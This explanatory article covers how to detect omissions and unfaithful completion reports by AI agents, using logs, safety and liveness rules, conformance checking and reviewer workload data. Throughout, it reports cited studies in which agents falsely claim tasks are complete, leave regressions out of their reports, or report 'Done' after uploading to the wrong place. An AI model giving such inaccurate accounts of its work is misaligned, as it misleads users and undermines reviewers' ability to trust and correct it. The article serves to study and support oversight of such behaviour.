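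Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI judge to examine 4,788 sessions from the same public collection. It found that agents oversold their work in 34.7% of sessions, though severely in only 1.8%. The two studies are not independent. Also, more than three quarters of Transluce's sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, no longer a recent model.

Transluce found omissions harder to detect than misdeeds, because the judge had to check the whole log to confirm that an action was missing. For similar reasons, Transluce chose not to measure behaviours such as laziness.

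Agents' reports seem more reliable when they admit a problem than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve other agents, compared final reports with the records of the work. Nine reports of completion conflicted with the records, but none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also left four regressions (results that had got worse) out of one report, although it had recorded them itself.

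An AI judge can do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the logs behind them and tried two methods. In the first, they asked the model whether it could find any unfaithful claims. In the second, called FaithDetector, they had it pick out each checkable claim and look for evidence in the log, guided by the kinds of error they had already found.

| | Open question | Claim by claim |
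|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims detected | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 4.2% | 2.2% |

The structured method did better on both measures, much as closed checks did for clinical notes. The researchers acknowledge that their answer key may share errors with the detector, so the method's advantage may be smaller in practice. Both methods also start from the claims in the report, so neither checks for skipped steps that the report never mentions.

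Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but it had missed one, a button on a chart. The best correction would list the six places it had updated and say that the button still needed a tooltip. Deleting the sentence would also remove the false claim, but it would tell the user less.

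Developers report progress on their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier models. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing Anthropic's card, 4.6% of the coding work summaries written by the previous version, Fable 5, were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, but that count is not specific to unfinished work.

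Fable 5's 4.6% looks very different from its result in the file-review experiment, where it misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs. The tests differ in many ways, but an especially important difference may be that in the summary test, the log of the coding session records the failures, such as tests that did not pass, so the model can read about them. When an agent never opens a file, the log has no entry showing the omission.

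### When a log can prove that a step is missing

An agent that manages customer accounts might have two rules: it must back up a customer's records before deleting them, and it must notify the customer after making a refund. The agent can break either rule by skipping a step, but the two failures look different in a log.

If the log contains a deletion and no earlier backup, the agent has broken the backup rule, and no later action can change that. But when the log contains a refund and no notification, the agent may not have sent the notification yet, and that remains possible however long the log gets.

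Computer scientists call the backup rule a safety property and the notification rule a liveness property, a distinction Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formalized in 1985. When an agent breaks a safety property, the log reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. Any finite log can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't refer to how much harm a mistake would cause.

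If *s* and *t* are times and the arrow means "implies", the backup rule is

for every *t*: delete(*t*) → there is an *s* < *t* with backup(*s*)

and the notification rule is

for every *t*: refund(*t*) → there is an *s* > *t* with notify(*s*).

A deadline turns the notification rule into a safety property:

for every *t*: refund(*t*) → there is an *s* with *t* < *s* ≤ *t* + 24 hours and notify(*s*).

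If an agent must send a notification within 24 hours of a refund, and it makes a refund at 10:00 on Monday, a log that runs past 10:00 on Tuesday without a notification proves that the agent broke the rule. The hospital triggers also used a deadline, which was 60 days for a colonoscopy.

For many tasks, a reviewer can treat the end of the job as the deadline for a required action. An agent told to "run the tests" must run them before submitting its final report. This works only if the agent has finished by then. If it has scheduled an e-mail for the next morning, the reviewer needs a later deadline and a log that extends past that deadline.

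The rule also has to specify the order of events, such as requiring a test run after the last change. In one AgentSWE case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program for repairing code produced the required reports for both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. A reviewer who searched the log for any test run would have found one.

Software can enforce some of these rules as the agent works. It can block the agent from deleting records that have no backup. When the agent fails to send a notification, there is no action to block, but the software can stop the agent from closing the customer's ticket until the notification has gone out.

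### Lining up the log with the procedure

Checking each rule separately becomes cumbersome for a long procedure. Process mining, which studies how organisations work by analysing their event logs, has a method called conformance checking that covers the whole procedure. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains that conformance checking identifies where a log differs from a model of the intended process. The method can also produce a fitness score for how closely the log follows the model. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes alignments, which pair logged actions with required steps, as the state of the art.

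Suppose an agent must close a customer's account by following a nine-step procedure. Its log contains eight actions, which line up with the procedure like this:

| Required step | Logged action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the ticket | Open the ticket | match |
| Verify the customer's identity | Verify the customer's identity | match |
| Look up the balance | Look up the balance | match |
| – | Look up the balance | extra |
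| Refund the balance | Refund the balance | match |
| Back up the records | – | **skipped** |
| Delete the account | Delete the account | match |
| Check that the account is gone | Check that the account is gone | match |
| Notify the customer | – | **skipped** |
| Close the ticket | Close the ticket | match |

The software looks for the alignment with the lowest total cost. If each skipped step and each extra action costs 1, this one costs 3. A common fitness formula compares that cost with the worst case, in which nothing matches and all eight actions and all nine steps count against the agent:

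fitness = 1 − 3 ÷ (8 + 9) = 0.82.

Now suppose the agent also notifies the customer before closing the ticket. The log has nine actions, the cost falls to 2, and the fitness rises to 1 − 2/18, or 0.89. The only skipped step is the backup, but the agent has deleted the customer's records and there is no copy. Another agent that completes all nine steps but looks up the balance three extra times does no harm, yet it scores lower, at 1 − 3/21, or 0.86.

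Longer procedures make the problem worse. An agent that completes 99 of 100 steps and skips only the backup scores 0.995.

The designer could give some skipped steps a larger penalty than others, such as 10 for a missing backup. That lowers the fitness in the nine-action example from 0.89 to 0.59, but the agent would still score 0.95 in the 100-step procedure. *Skill-Use* (2026) scores agents partly by the weighted share of prescribed actions they take, which can hide a critical omission in the same way. The list of skipped steps is more useful than the score, because a reviewer can reject the work if any critical step is on it. Similarly, for clinical notes, flagging any missing critical fact worked better than averaging.

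Weights can also fail when the agent acts in the wrong order. Suppose it deletes the account and then runs the backup, which saves nothing. The alignment can match only one of the two actions. If it matches the deletion, it counts the backup as both skipped and extra, for a total penalty of 11. If it matches the backup, it counts the deletion as both skipped and extra, for a total penalty of 2. The software chooses the alignment with the lower total, so the heavy penalty for a missing backup never applies. A rule requiring a backup before every deletion would catch the mistake.

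Unlike this example, a real log may also contain a database command instead of the words "back up the records", so someone has to match commands to steps. *PSPA-Bench* (2026) used a language model to match 100 logs from smartphone agents to the steps of their tasks, and the model's matches agreed with human judgements in 93% of cases. If that rate applied to each step independently, a nine-step procedure would contain at least one wrong match about half the time. A reviewer should therefore read the relevant part of the log before concluding that the agent skipped a critical step.

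### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer needs the original requirements, the log and the resulting state of whatever the agent worked on, because the log and the state reveal different omissions.

| Omission | What the log contains | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not run the tests after its last change | No test command after that change | Usually nothing |
| The agent did not ask before deleting | No question before the deletion | Usually nothing |
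| The agent sent its work to the wrong place | A successful upload | The intended destination has not changed |
| The agent updated one of two forms | Edits to one form | The other form is still the old version |

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to update a pull request, a proposed code change that other developers review before it becomes part of the project. The agent combined the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request was unchanged. Every command had succeeded, and the user found the omission only by looking at the pull request.

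A reviewer should check an agent's work against requirements taken from the user's request or an established procedure. An agent may turn a request with six requirements into a to-do list with five. Its to-do list, log and summary will then agree, and a reviewer who compares only those records will not notice the missing requirement. A separate list made from the request would reveal it, unless that list leaves out the same requirement.

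Some comparisons need no judgement. In the file-review experiment, ordinary software identified the unopened files by searching the log for lines from each file. A user could receive a list of unopened files with the agent's report.

### When a missing entry is not an omission

An agent may have a good reason to skip a step. For example, if the customer's balance is zero, there is nothing to refund. The procedure should therefore state when a step can be skipped, and the log should contain evidence that the condition was met, such as a balance lookup that returned zero. Without that evidence, an agent could justify any omission by claiming that the step was unnecessary.

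Whether a skipped action counts as an omission also depends on the request. An agent looking for a particular bug may sensibly leave most files unopened, unless the user asked for a review of every file.

Some actions are missing from the log that the reviewer sees. In Smyth and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs, and the software stored the subagents' activity separately. The researchers had to collect those records before counting, or they would have counted a file as unread even when a subagent had read it. People may also complete a step themselves, such as by running the tests on their own computer.

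Other actions have effects that the log does not confirm. In one session, an agent installed software packages and reported that the installation had created a particular file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted it because installation normally creates that file. Looking for the file would settle the question faster than studying the log.

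Missing actions are hardest to identify when a task has no written procedure. If a developer asks for "a better search page", it is unclear whether the agent should have tested it on a phone. Yang and colleagues did not count a report as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test. That seems fair for judging a report's honesty, but their 37.2% figure therefore doesn't include every agent that should have tested its work and didn't.

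A team can reduce this uncertainty by keeping a list of what every task requires, such as a test for each bug fix, and adding each task's own requirements before the agent starts. A requirement that the reviewer thinks of only after seeing the work may be a good reason to ask for more, but it is weak evidence that the agent failed to do what the user wanted.

### More changes than reviewers can read

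This checking takes time, and agents are increasing the amount of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

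The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviews changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
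| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Given the growth in volume, the number of pull requests without a comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled. A reviewer may read the code carefully and approve it without commenting, so these figures do not show how many reviews were superficial. The company had also encouraged AI use and placed no limit on spending, so the change may have been smaller elsewhere. Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure, though. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

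These reviewers cannot read every log in full. Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on the claims that determine what a team accepts, merges or releases. To catch omissions, software could compare each log with the requirements and show the reviewer only the critical steps it could not find. He and colleagues did not study such checks, and the company's AI reviews may have been no better at finding omissions than the AI judges of clinical notes.

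The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise as AI use grew. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but note that the measure does not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

How often developers reverse an agent's changes is a poor measure of omissions, because they usually reverse a change when it has broken something. If a change meets two requirements and ignores a third, a developer is more likely to add the missing part than to reverse the change and lose the two parts that work.

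He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written pull request. The pull request's author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. But a developer who adds a missing requirement may well label it a new feature, so this comparison could also miss omissions.
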